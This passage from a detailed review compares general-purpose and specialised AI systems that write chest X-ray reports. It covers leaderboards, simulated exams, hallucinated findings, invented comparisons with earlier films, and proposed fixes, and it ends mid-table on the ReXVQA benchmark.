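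The organisers also had a stake in the result, because the laboratory that runs ReXrank developed MedVersa, according to the trade publication DOTmed. The 2024 paper ranked models mainly by RadCliQ, whereas the challenge used FineRadScore. On RadCliQ, MoERad-IU would have narrowly beaten MedVersa. This matters for the order of the top models, but much less for GPT-4o, which came 23rd on RadCliQ.

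Large tables can also contain clerical errors. In November 2024, ReXrank's *Open-Source Radiology Report Generation Leaderboard* placed GPT4V 15th of 16 on the private films. All six of its scores on those films match its scores on CheXpert Plus, as do LLM-CXR's, so someone probably copied the wrong rows. The challenge results give GPT4V a RadCliQ of about 1.59 on the private films, instead of the leaderboard's 2.32. The lower score is considerably better, but it would have raised GPT4V by only one place.

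The ReXrank leaderboard has been slow to add newer general-purpose models. A July 2025 copy of the site still lists GPT4V as the only general-purpose model. Harrison.ai's July 2026 report includes newer ReXGradient scores, but only for specialised and medical models.

### Normal and abnormal films

The most useful result of the challenge is that every model did worse on abnormal films than on normal ones. MAIRA-2 did best on normal films, where 92% of its reports contained no significant error. On abnormal films, MedVersa did best with 43.3%, followed by CXRMate-ED with 43.1% and MAIRA-2 with 42.0%.

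Zhang and colleagues' term "error-free" is too generous for these abnormal reports. They also applied a stricter test, counting reports with no "actionable" error. On abnormal films, only 11.7% of MedVersa's reports and 13.0% of CXRMate-ED's passed. For most models, the pass rate was 60–75% on normal films and 5–15% on abnormal ones. Some reports may have failed because many reference reports mention changes since an earlier film that the models were not given.

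As in the reader studies, the overall average depends strongly on the mix of normal and abnormal films. MAIRA-2's scores for the two groups and for the whole set imply that about 60% of the studies were abnormal. With that mix, about 62% of its reports would be free of significant errors, compared with 82% in a clinic where 80% of films are normal.

*RadMatch* shows how much a mostly normal test set can exaggerate a model's performance. It includes a description of a normal chest that is the same for every patient. Lower scores are better.

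| IU-Xray, 590 studies | Missed findings | False findings | Total error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.369 |
| Fixed normal text | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.381 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.393 |
| CheXOne | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.436 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.437 |

MAIRA-2's lead over the fixed text, which never mentions disease, is small enough to be due to chance. CheXOne, a specialised model, missed the fewest findings but reported so many false ones that it did worse than the fixed text. A good score on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a model, general-purpose or specialised, can read films.

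### Differences between hospitals

The challenge also compared the models' rankings at 30 of the 67 sites. MAIRA-2 came first at eight of them and rarely fell below sixth. MedVersa, the overall leader, came first at several sites but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. CXRMate's rank ranged from first to 21st.

These swings in rank probably exaggerate the real differences. The top eight models' FineRadScores lie between 2.11 and 2.15, and a site contributed about 150 studies on average, so chance alone could move a model many places at a small site. A fall in rank also doesn't necessarily mean a model made more errors at that site, because the others may have done better.

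Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training data made MedVersa and MAIRA-2 more consistent than Libra, another specialised model, but their results don't support this well. They name Libra and MAIRA-2 as the two steadiest models, and MedVersa had some of the largest falls.

The public collections give clearer evidence that a model's performance can depend on where its training films came from. MoERad-IU, whose name refers to the Indiana collection, had the best BLEU, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ results on IU-Xray. On MIMIC-CXR it ranked 21st by FineRadScore, one place above GPT-4o, and its GREEN score was 0.174 against GPT-4o's 0.161. A specialised model can lose nearly all its advantage over a general-purpose one when the films come from another hospital. A hospital that wants to use a specialised model would need to test it on its own films, since a national average could hide a poor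 result there.

### A simulated radiology examination

The most detailed results for current general-purpose models come from Harrison.ai. Mall and colleagues simulated the Short Cases part of the examination for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists, a British qualification for radiologists. Their version has 16 sheets of 25 films, all abnormal. About 56% of the films show the chest, and the rest show bones, joints or the abdomen. The model being tested describes the findings in its own words, and a language model awards up to five marks per film, mainly for the diagnosis.

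HR1.5 is the basic version of Harrison.Rad 1.5. HR1.5+ is an agent that can also consult the company's other models.

| System | Median mark out of 125 | Mean mark (95% confidence interval) | Sheets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR1.5+ | 86.5 | 74.8 (61.4–87.2) | 10 of 16 |
| HR1.5 | 73.5 | 63.5 (52.6–73.5) | 8 of 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44 | 44.6 (39.2–50.0) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 | 36.9 (32.7–40.8) | 0 |
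| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23 | 23.6 (17.8–29.8) | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 18 | 21.7 (15.6–28.4) | 0 |

HR1.5+ leads GPT-5.4 by 42.5 marks on the median but by 30 on the mean. HR1.5+'s mean is much lower than its median because it did very badly on some sheets. The two systems' confidence intervals still don't overlap.

The number of passes is less reliable than the marks because the pass mark is uncertain. Mall and colleagues estimated a pass mark for each sheet, about 73 on average, using a method examiners use to predict what a barely competent candidate would score. They say their own radiologists' pass mark was "significantly lower (~50%)". If 50% means half the available marks, or 62.5, GPT-5.4 would still fail a typical sheet. If it means half the original pass mark, or about 37, GPT-5.4 would pass many sheets.

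An examination with no normal films also suits a system that tends to report abnormalities. Mall and colleagues ran a second simulation, based on a format that the college retired in 2025, in which about half the films were normal. Each sheet had 30 films and a pass mark of 54 out of 60. HR1.5+ passed 11 of 70 sheets, while the simpler HR1.5 passed 17. Mall and colleagues attribute the difference to HR1.5+'s more detailed answers, which lost marks on normal films. None of the general-purpose models passed a sheet in this format either.

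The company wrote the examination, chose the films, set the pass marks and ran its competitors' models. It says it used none of these films for training. However, its settings may have put its competitors' models at a disadvantage. It ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, so the model had to answer without working through the film first. Gemini could reason but had a limit of 512 tokens, and some of its answers may have been cut short if that limit included the reasoning.

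Claude was limited to 100 tokens, or about 75 words, while HR1.5 was allowed 300 tokens. In one of the company's published examples, Claude began its report with a heading and a note on technique before the findings, an introduction that would use up much of a 100-token answer. Claude's 23 marks are therefore weak evidence of how well it reads films.

The company ran CheXOne both with and without reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much reasoning can matter. Reasoning raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about chest films from 72.7% to 77.6%, but slightly lowered its score on written reports for ReXGradient, from 66.6% to 65.0%. If GPT-5.4 behaves similarly, reasoning might improve its multiple-choice answers but would not close a 30-mark gap in free descriptions, though this is only a guess because CheXOne is a much smaller model.

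### Choosing an answer and describing a film

The gap nearly disappears when the models choose from fixed options. On 12,103 closed questions about chest films, HR1.5 answered 79.0% correctly and GPT-5.4 77.5%. HR1.5+, which did best in the examination, scored 76.2%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 59.5%. A language model wrote the questions and the wrong options from the original case data, and radiologists checked them.

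The results by type of question help to explain why. These figures include other parts of the body as well as the chest.

| Question | Guessing | HR1.5 | GPT-5.4 | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side is the finding on? | 33.3% | 85.4% | 88.2% | 50.2% |
| Which diagnosis is correct? | 25% | 82.0% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Is this finding present? | 50% | 81.2% | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| Is the film normal or abnormal? | 50% | 82.8% | 70.6% | 63.8% |

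GPT-5.4 does best, relative to HR1.5, on questions that contain the most hints. A question about which side is affected usually implies that there is something to find, and a list of diagnoses narrows the possibilities to four. GPT-5.4 is 12 points behind HR1.5 when asked whether an image is normal or abnormal, which gives no hint about what to look for. Anyone who writes a report has to start with that question, but it makes up only a small part of the test. Of the closed questions from ReXGradient, the source of most of the chest questions, 83% ask for a diagnosis.

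Suppose a multiple-choice question shows a film of cancer that has spread to both lungs, and the options are metastases, pneumothorax, a broken rib and an enlarged heart. A model that detects only scattered white patches can answer correctly by ruling out the other three, but without the options it may call the patches pneumonia. Mall and colleagues asked models to report on a real film of this kind from the image alone. GPT-5.4 diagnosed pneumonia, Gemini and Claude diagnosed infection or another non-cancerous disease, and HR1.5+ recognised the metastases. When the patient's history was added, Gemini and Claude recognised them too, but GPT-5.4 still diagnosed pneumonia.

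The company picked that example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. MedGemma-27B's results are stronger evidence that a model can do well at one of the two skills and poorly at the other. It beat GPT-5.4 on diagnosis questions, but it was close to guessing when asked whether a finding was present, and its median mark in the examination was 18. It may have got some diagnoses right from the wording of the options, since models can sometimes answer such questions without the image.

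A written report also gives a model many more chances to go wrong than a closed question, which tests one decision and can't detect anything else the model might have invented. If a model made five independent decisions about each film and got each one right 80% of the time, it would get all five right on only 33% of films.

However, GPT-5.4 doesn't always lag behind on open questions. On RadBench, another of the company's tests, it scored 78.3% on the automatic Findings-Diagnosis score, compared with 73.9% for HR1.5. When a language model judged the answers, HR1.5 led by 37.1% to 33.3%. Only 69 cases remained usable, so neither difference means much. Some RadBench questions are very specific, such as what complication has affected a stent, and this may help GPT-5.4 in the same way as a list of options.

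The choice of score also affects the ranking of the company's own model. On ReXGradient reports, HR1.5+ came first with 73.0% when a language model judged the findings. On the automatic version of the score, HR1.5+ got only 43.1%, and MedGemma-4B came first with 50.5%. Mall and colleagues argue that the automatic version handles structured reports badly. This is plausible, but they have an interest in preferring the score on which their product ranks first.

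### GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against medical models

General-purpose models do better in a comparison by another developer. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested report writing on CheXpert Plus and IU-Xray. Many of them work for Alibaba, which developed ClinFusion, a medical generalist model that also reads CT and MRI scans. They used GPT-4.1 to list the abnormalities that each generated report matched, missed or invented. Each cell gives the F1, with precision and recall in brackets. All three are percentages, apparently averaged over reports, so the F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

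| Model | Type | CheXpert Plus | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 40.2 (49.1 / 38.1) | 50.6 (55.3 / 50.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 33.0 (38.4 / 33.5) | 54.4 (56.8 / 55.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General-purpose | 28.9 (33.8 / 28.3) | 37.7 (39.2 / 39.2) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General-purpose | 27.3 (30.6 / 27.9) | 40.0 (40.8 / 41.0) |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical generalist | 22.5 (26.9 / 21.9) | 40.1 (41.3 / 40.7) |
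| Lingshu-32B | Medical generalist | 22.8 (28.0 / 21.5) | 41.3 (44.5 / 40.5) |
| Hulu-Med-32B | Medical generalist | 39.6 (51.0 / 35.5) | 48.2 (53.5 / 46.8) |
| ClinFusion-8B | Medical generalist | 37.8 (46.4 / 35.3) | 57.3 (63.3 / 55.8) |
| ClinFusion-32B | Medical generalist | 48.0 (56.1 / 46.6) | 55.6 (60.2 / 54.7) |

GPT-5.2 had a higher F1 on both collections than every medical model except those from ClinFusion's developer, though its lead over Hulu-Med-32B was small. ClinFusion-32B beat GPT-5.2 by 8 points on CheXpert Plus and 5 on IU-Xray. The table has no dedicated report generator such as MAIRA-2 or Harrison.Rad, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 compares with the systems that did best in the reader studies.

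Medical training helped some of these models. ClinFusion-8B is based on Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored only 16.8 on CheXpert Plus and 36.7 on IU-Xray, though ClinFusion's developers also added more vision encoders. But newer general-purpose models can outperform older medical ones. Lingshu-32B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 22.8 on CheXpert Plus, compared with 17.3 for the original model, but the newer Qwen3-VL-32B scored 27.3 without that training.

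ClinFusion also gained from tools built for chest films. When the 32B version could use two classifiers for radiographic findings and CheXagent, a specialised report generator, its F1 rose from 48.0 to 54.8 on CheXpert Plus but by less than a point on IU-Xray.

These scores depend heavily on information that the models received along with the image. Before each test, GPT-4.1 extracted from the reference report the reason for the examination and the areas of the body to describe, with instructions not to reveal any findings. Without this information, ClinFusion-8B's F1 fell from 37.8 to 10.8 on CheXpert Plus and from 57.3 to 8.9 on IU-Xray. Lingshu-7B's scores fell to almost the same level, nearly eliminating the difference between the two models.

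Yuan and colleagues explain that unguided models lose precision because they describe areas the reference report doesn't cover. But ClinFusion-8B's recall on CheXpert Plus also fell without guidance, from 35.3% to 10.7%, and describing extra areas should not make a model miss findings that are in the reference. Unless the drop reflects how the scoring treats normal films, the guidance must also have helped the models find abnormalities. A radiologist knows why a patient needs a film, but doesn't get a list of areas taken from the finished report. The F1 scores in the table are therefore probably higher than these models would achieve in practice.

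The prompt can also change a score without improving the reading. When Yuan and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B for longer reports, its RadGraph F1 on IU-Xray rose from 16.3 to 33.0, but the judge's F1 fell from 36.7 to 33.6 because the longer reports matched more of the abnormalities but also contained more invented ones. A general-purpose model could therefore climb several places on a leaderboard that used RadGraph just by writing more.

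To check the automatic scores, six radiologists ranked reports for 300 cases without knowing which system had written them. They ranked ClinFusion, both with and without its tools, above Gemini 3 Flash and Hulu-Med. The F1 from GPT-4.1 agreed with their rankings better than ten other automatic scores did, but it identified their favourite report in only 55.5% of cases. Only 100 of the cases were chest films, and the rest were CT scans, for which ClinFusion has a dedicated encoder. The radiologists did not rank any reports by GPT-5.2, the strongest general-purpose model on CheXpert Plus.

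## Sorting the errors: invented findings, missed findings and unsupported statements

Two systems with the same error rate can mislead a doctor in different ways. One may report a pneumothorax that isn't there, while another misses a real one or calls it "unchanged" without having seen an earlier film. *HalluCXR* has the most detailed breakdown of such errors for recent general-purpose models. Its headline figure of 71% combines several kinds of error, and the mix depends heavily on what the researchers asked the models.

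### Errors on normal and abnormal films

Wang and Li took 856 frontal films of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR and used the labels extracted from their reports to sort them into 153 normal films, 212 with one finding, 241 with two or three, and 250 with four or more. Six models read every film: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, the open general-purpose models InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP compares the film with a list of findings and names those that match closely enough, instead of writing prose.

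For each film, the models had to describe everything visible, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and list the diseases that could explain the film (a differential diagnosis). This produced 15,408 answers. A keyword search that allowed for negation compared every answer with 12 labels. Gemini then judged every model's answers, including its own but excluding GPT-5.1's, and sorted the errors by type and severity.

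The table shows the share of answers in which the keyword search found at least one invented or missed finding.

| Films | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 89.1% | 7.6% |
| One finding | 78.8% | 66.5% | 81.1% |
| Two or three findings | 76.2% | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Four or more findings | 70.0% | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| All | 71.1% | 71.2% | 61.9% |

A normal film shows no disease to miss, so every error on one is an invented finding. GPT-5.1 and Gemini have almost the same overall error rate, but Gemini is much more likely to report disease on a normal film. It would therefore make far more errors than GPT-5.1 in a clinic where most films are normal.

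### The effect of the prompt

| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Describe all findings | 86.9% | 95.7% |
| Is this finding present? | 29.8% | 20.8% |
| Give a differential diagnosis | 96.5% | 97.2% |

The differential diagnosis rates are a weak measure of how well the models read films, because the prompt invites speculation. The rates for open descriptions are more informative, but they look worse than they are because an answer counts as wrong if even one of its 12 labels is wrong. If a model got each label right 85% of the time, independently of the others, about 86% of its answers would contain an error.

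The yes-or-no results look much better, but the correct answer was "yes" for 79% of the questions. A program that always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time, almost exactly Gemini's rate. Wang and Li report balanced accuracies of 74.2% for GPT-5.1 and 52.7% for Gemini. Combined with the error rates, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 67% and a specificity of about 81% for GPT-5.1. Gemini's sensitivity was about 98% and its specificity about 7%, so it answered "yes" to nearly every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same tendency in the pneumothorax test.

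Wang and Li recommend yes-or-no questions as an easy first defence against hallucination. Their results don't support this for Gemini, whose answers were barely better than guesswork. The method also requires someone to know which finding to ask about, and a doctor who suspects a pneumothorax may not think to ask about a broken rib.

### Inventing findings and missing them

The keyword search counted 4,039 fabrications and 1,303 omissions in GPT-5.1's answers, a ratio of about three to one. For Gemini, the language-model judge counted 6,143 fabrications and 1,061 omissions, or about six to one. Part of the difference may come from the counting method. The judge could also list errors outside the 12 labels, and it was very strict. Of the 210 answers checked by both the judge and human annotators, the annotators found no error in 38, but the judge reported an error in 34 of those.

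On average, a film in this test had fewer than two of the 12 findings and lacked about ten, so GPT-5.1 had roughly six times as many chances to invent a finding as to miss one. By a rough count, it missed more than a third of the findings that were present and invented fewer than a quarter of those that were absent. Its ratio therefore doesn't mean that it is more prone to invent findings than to miss them, which helps to reconcile the result with earlier tests, in which OpenAI's models mostly overlooked abnormalities.

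Across all six models, the most frequent invented findings were lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and cardiomegaly (24.1%). The models missed rarer findings most often, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. Wang and Li suggest that the models have learned which findings are common and report those whatever the image shows. This is plausible, but the miss rates for rare findings come from very few films, 18 with a fracture and 21 with a pneumothorax. "Lung opacity" is also so broad a term that a model can easily use it for a shadow the radiologist named more specifically.

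Invented findings vary widely in how much they matter. For *RadMatch*, researchers inserted errors into chest and abdominal reports and intended every one to be clinically significant. Four radiologists who didn't know which errors had been planned still graded 71% of the added findings as insignificant. A raw count of invented findings therefore probably exaggerates the harm. A missed finding can be harder to catch than an invented one, because nothing in the report directs the reader to the part of the film that needs checking.

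### Length and confidence as warning signs

Chatbot users have no reference report to check the answers against, so Wang and Li looked for warning signs in the answers themselves. Answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. Length alone predicted errors with an area under the curve of 0.782 for all models together and 0.898 for Gemini. A threshold of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the correct ones.

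Most of this effect comes from the prompt. Yes-or-no answers are short and usually right by this count, while differential diagnoses are long and nearly always contain something the labels don't. The area under the curve fell to 0.645 for open descriptions alone and to 0.449, slightly worse than chance, for yes-or-no answers. It stayed at 0.789 for differential diagnoses, but about two thirds of the error-free answers to that prompt came from BiomedCLIP, whose answers average 128 characters. Length therefore distinguished BiomedCLIP from the chatbots more than it distinguished error-free answers from the others. GPT-5.1's open descriptions average 2,084 characters, so the 745-character threshold would flag almost all of them.

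The models also had to give their confidence as a percentage. Wang and Li compared it with accuracy using the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The gap was 41 percentage points for GPT-5.1. It was 73 points for Qwen2-VL, because the model gave 100% confidence for 89% of its answers and most of those contained errors. A doctor should therefore not treat a confident answer from either model as more likely to be right.

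Gemini's calibration gap was only 11 points. That is hard to believe for a model with errors in 71% of its answers, because its average stated confidence would have had to be 40% or less. More likely, the usable confidence figures came mostly from its short yes-or-no answers. The prompts asked for the confidence at the end, and a 512-token limit may have cut off many longer answers before that point.

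### What voting gains and loses

Wang and Li also combined the six models and accepted a finding only if enough of them reported it. The table applies their error rates to 100 findings that are present and 600 that are absent, close to the proportions in their test.

| Rule | Found | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model reports it | 88 | 12 | 197 |
| At least two models | 70 | 30 | 89 |
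| At least three models | 47 | 53 | 32 |
| At least four models | 27 | 73 | 5 |
| Votes weighted by calibration | 64 | 36 | 59 |
| Votes weighted by past performance on each finding | 48 | 52 | 30 |

Every rule that reduces invented findings also increases missed ones. Requiring three votes removes five sixths of the invented findings but misses more than half of the real ones. This could be acceptable if a radiologist will read every film anyway and the models only suggest extra things to check, but it would be dangerous if films with no accepted findings were read last.

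The paper's headline result is that voting cuts fabrication by up to 84.8%. That figure compares the last row of the table with the first, which accepts anything that at least one of the six models mentions. Few people would use that rule, so the figure doesn't show how much voting improves on the best single model. The rule based on calibration is also questionable, because it gives Gemini 39.5% of the total weight based on a doubtful calibration score.

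### How far to trust the study

The biggest weakness of *HalluCXR* is its reference standard, because labels taken from the original reports miss findings that the radiologists left out. Wang and Li checked 250 answers by hand, and the keyword search agreed well with them (an F1 of 0.959). But the annotators were two of the paper's co-authors, trained in clinical informatics rather than radiology. Their check shows that the search could identify the findings mentioned in an answer and compare them with the labels, but not that the labels matched the films.

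The films also come from one hospital, with about four per patient on average. They are therefore less varied than the same number of films from different patients and hospitals would be, and the study's margins of error are probably too narrow.

None of the six models was a specialised report generator. BiomedCLIP comes closest, but it only matches images to labels. The study therefore can't show whether a system such as MAIRA-2 would have scored much better than 71% under the same rules. Evidence on how specialised generators fail must come from other studies, and much of it concerns a different kind of error.

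### Statements the image cannot support

A radiologist's report contains a lot of information that isn't in the image. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, list comparisons with earlier films, previous procedures, recommendations and records of who reported the findings to which doctor. Their example report ends with a note that the radiologist phoned in the findings at 4 p.m. A model that learns to write such notes could have serious consequences, because a reader may assume that someone has already dealt with an urgent finding.

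Specialised generators learn these phrases from their training reports. In *LLM-RG4*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise statements that could not have come from a model's input, and applied it to reports that several systems had written from a single frontal film.

| Source of the report | Reports with at least one unsupported statement |
|---|---|
| R2GenGPT | 91.7% |
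| PromptMRG | 89.6% |
| R2Gen | 77.9% |
| CheXagent | 54.9% |
| Original radiologists' reports | 88.5% |
| LLM-RG4 | 1.5% |

The radiologists' 88.5% is not an error rate, because they usually had the earlier films and the patient's history. Several of the generators reproduced the way radiologists write reports without having that information.

Developers can't keep comparisons with earlier scans out of the training reports just by choosing patients with no earlier film in the collection. Wang and colleagues looked at MIMIC-CXR reports where the collection holds a single frontal view and no previous examination. About 40% of those in the training set still contained a comparison, perhaps with a scan the collection doesn't include.

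When a model invents a comparison, a false "stable" may delay treatment and a false "worsening" may lead to an unnecessary procedure, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. The invented comparison can also take the place of useful information, since "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged.

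In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider references to nonexistent examinations easier to detect than false findings or omissions, which often go unnoticed. That is probably true if the patient has never had a chest film. But if an earlier film exists and the model didn't receive it, "unchanged" looks like an ordinary comparison, and the reader would have to open the old film to find out that it is baseless.

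Newer systems still make these errors. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, tested their generator on 22 examinations from outside its training data. Physicians found unsupported comparisons in 9 of its reports, compared with 20 from a baseline system, and unsupported statements about devices in 7, compared with 15. But the new system still identified findings very poorly on these examinations, with an F1 of 0.071, compared with 0.483 on MIMIC-CXR.

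### Cleaning the training reports

The most direct remedy is to remove the unsupported phrases before training. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* estimates that rewriting all of MIMIC-CXR with GPT-3 would cost $92,000, and instead trains a small model to mark each word as "keep" or "remove".

Deleting words works for a phrase like "no interval change from prior CT", but not for "heart size is stable", where an editor has to replace "stable" with a description of the heart and may need to look at the film to do so. Deletions can also damage the grammar, as in one of the team's cleaned sentences: "There is seen moderate congestive heart failure vascular cephalization."

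Nguyen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reports instead, so that "new large right pneumothorax" became "large right pneumothorax". A generator trained on the original reports produced unsupported statements in 32.2% of its reports, compared with 18.5% for one trained on the rewritten reports. Both generators also received the reason for the examination. Without it, the second generator's rate fell further, to 12.8%, probably because the reason often mentions an earlier examination and the model repeats that mention. But including the reason improved the reports in other respects.

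Li and colleagues object that even when cleaning works, a model trained only on reports without comparisons can't make valid comparisons when a hospital supplies the earlier film.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid unsupported statements by fitting each training report to its inputs. They prepared reports for four situations, with or without a side view and with or without an earlier report. In up to three rounds, a language model rewrote each report and a classifier checked it for statements the inputs couldn't support. They discarded a report if the rewriting had changed its disease labels. The trained model wrote comparisons only when it had an earlier report. In each of the four situations, at most 2.1% of its reports contained an unsupported statement.

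The rewritten data probably matter more than the model's design. When Wang and colleagues retrained an older generator, CXRMate, on the same reports, its rate was also about 1%. These figures may be somewhat too low, because the classifier that measured them also helped to clean the training data, and errors it missed then could have been missed again. The method doesn't prevent ordinary fabrications. In a published example, LLM-RG4 reported a small pneumothorax when given two views, although the radiologist had seen none.

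### Training against invented examinations

Developers can also correct a model that has already learned the habit. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used pairs of reports for the same film. The rejected report in each pair was the radiologist's original, with its comparisons, and the preferred one was a version from which GPT-4 had removed them. Training minimises

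loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

p is the probability the model being trained gives to a report, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the preferred report becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

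Most sentences in the two reports are the same, so the standard method can also penalise correct statements in the rejected report. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried giving the shared sentences half weight or no weight. The first two columns of results below come from an automatic search for comparison words. For the last column, a radiologist or radiology trainee judged the reports for 33 films without knowing which model had written them.

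| Model | Lines per report that refer to an earlier examination | Reports with any such reference | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Ordinary training on the edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preference training, full weight | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preference training, half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preference training, no weight | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

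The half-weight version removed the most comparisons, but it had major errors in 28 of the 33 reports, compared with 21 for the original model. With so few films, the difference could be chance, but the half-weight version's RadGraph F1 also fell significantly on the full test set of 1,383 studies, so the loss of accuracy is probably real. The full-weight version is the better choice because it removed more than two thirds of the comparisons without a measurable loss of accuracy.

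Ordinary training on the edited reports barely helped, from which Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better training data alone cannot solve the problem. Their experiment doesn't justify such a general conclusion, because GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references and the model was still learning from text with many comparisons. The results for LLM-RG4 suggest that more thorough cleaning can work.

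Li and colleagues adjust the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. They compare its activity on reports with and without comparisons to earlier films, find the direction in which the two differ, and shift the activity in the opposite direction. A hospital could switch this off whenever it supplies an earlier film. In BiomedGPT, a medical generalist model, the average score from a detector of references to earlier films fell modestly, from 0.237 to 0.189, while the macro F1 for findings rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The method was less effective in LLaVA-Med, which feeds image tokens into a language model much as MAIRA-1 does.

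Giving the model the missing information helps only modestly. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with earlier studies, extra views and the reason for the examination. Invented references to time fell by 12.2% in the findings and 18.0% in the impression, so most remained. The reports also improved in other ways, so this information is still worth supplying. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, a company that develops medical AI.

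### Invented measurements

Unsupported measurements need a different remedy. To measure how far a breathing tube ends above the point where the windpipe divides, a system needs the location of both points and the number of millimetres each pixel represents. A report generator can write "4 cm" without measuring anything, because radiologists often write that figure.

*FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks such statements with separate tools. In the paper's example, a draft puts the tube 6 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. A language model turns this into a request to measure the distance, then writes a short program that runs the tools. One tool checks whether there is a tube, another locates its tip and the dividing point, and a third converts the distance from pixels to centimetres. The system then corrects the number, in this case to about 4 cm, or deletes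 the sentence if it finds no tube.

Across 11 report generators, the average error fell by 58%, from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm. Heiman and colleagues call this a 135% improvement because they divide the reduction by the new error instead of the original one. Ten of the 11 models improved, but RadFM's average error rose from 0.65 cm to 1.04 cm. The team's radiologists reviewed the 20 failures and found that the software had mistaken another tube for the breathing tube in 60% of them, and that haze obscured the division of the windpipe in 35%.

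An average error of 0.82 cm is still large for this purpose. The system treats any position from 3 to 7 cm as correct, so an error of that size could easily cause it to misclassify a tube near either limit. The checker also acts only when the draft mentions a breathing tube, so it can't correct an omission. Running it on every film found more of the missed tubes but also reported many more tubes that weren't there.

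### How the errors of the two kinds of system differ

The same study is one of the few that directly compare what general-purpose and specialised systems invent. Only 20% of the breathing tubes that GPT-4V reported were in the reference, compared with 63% for MAIRA-2, 70% for CheXagent and 73% for MedVersa. However, the figure was only 8% for LLM-CXR, which was also trained on chest films, so specialised training doesn't always prevent this error.

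General-purpose models seem to err mainly in identifying what is on the film. Whether they invent or miss findings varies with the model and the prompt. For example, Gemini constantly answered "yes", while GPT-5.4 failed to report oedema. The better specialised generators invent fewer findings, but they are prone to making statements about examinations and events they had no information about. These unsupported statements may explain why MAIRA-2 had a higher hallucination rate than Gemini in the 2026 reader study.

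Both kinds of system miss findings. The generator by Fan and colleagues found only about half of the labelled abnormalities in MIMIC-CXR, the collection it was trained on. A radiologist checking a draft from either kind of system therefore has to search the whole film for missed findings. Every comparison, measurement and mention of a phone call in a specialised generator's draft is also worth checking against the patient's records.

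The remedies also differ. The developer of a specialised generator can rewrite the training reports, which has nearly eliminated unsupported statements in at least one system. A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot can't do that, and changing the prompt may only replace invented findings with missed ones. Separate measuring tools are more promising because they don't need access to the model. *FactCheXcker* raised the share of GPT-4V's reported breathing tubes that were really there from 20% to 58%, but about two in five were still invented.

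## Checking that the answer comes from the image

A model can answer a question about a chest film correctly without using the film. Sometimes the wording of the question is enough. For example, pneumonia is a good guess if the question mentions fever and a cough. Common findings are also safe guesses, which may be one reason models report them so often. Radiologists describe normal films in such similar words that a model can predict much of the report. Hyland and colleagues found that MAIRA-1's highest-scoring reports were mostly for films without findings, where the report follows a standard format.

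Training does little to prevent this when the text is informative enough. It rewards a model for making the right answer probable, whatever the model relied on. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) expresses the benefit of looking as

lowest training loss without the image − lowest training loss with the image = information the image adds to the question

If the question already reveals most of the answer, adding the image improves accuracy only slightly, and a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training as one that uses it. Across ten subject areas, adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

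### ReXVQA

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, June 2025) introduced what was then the largest set of multiple-choice questions about chest films. It has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 ReXGradient studies. About 37% of the questions are about absent findings, 36% about findings that are present, 21% about the diagnosis, 6% about location and fewer than 1% about geometry, such as measurements. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports without being given the films.

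| Model | Overall | Present findings | Absent findings | Diagnosis | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 83.2% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
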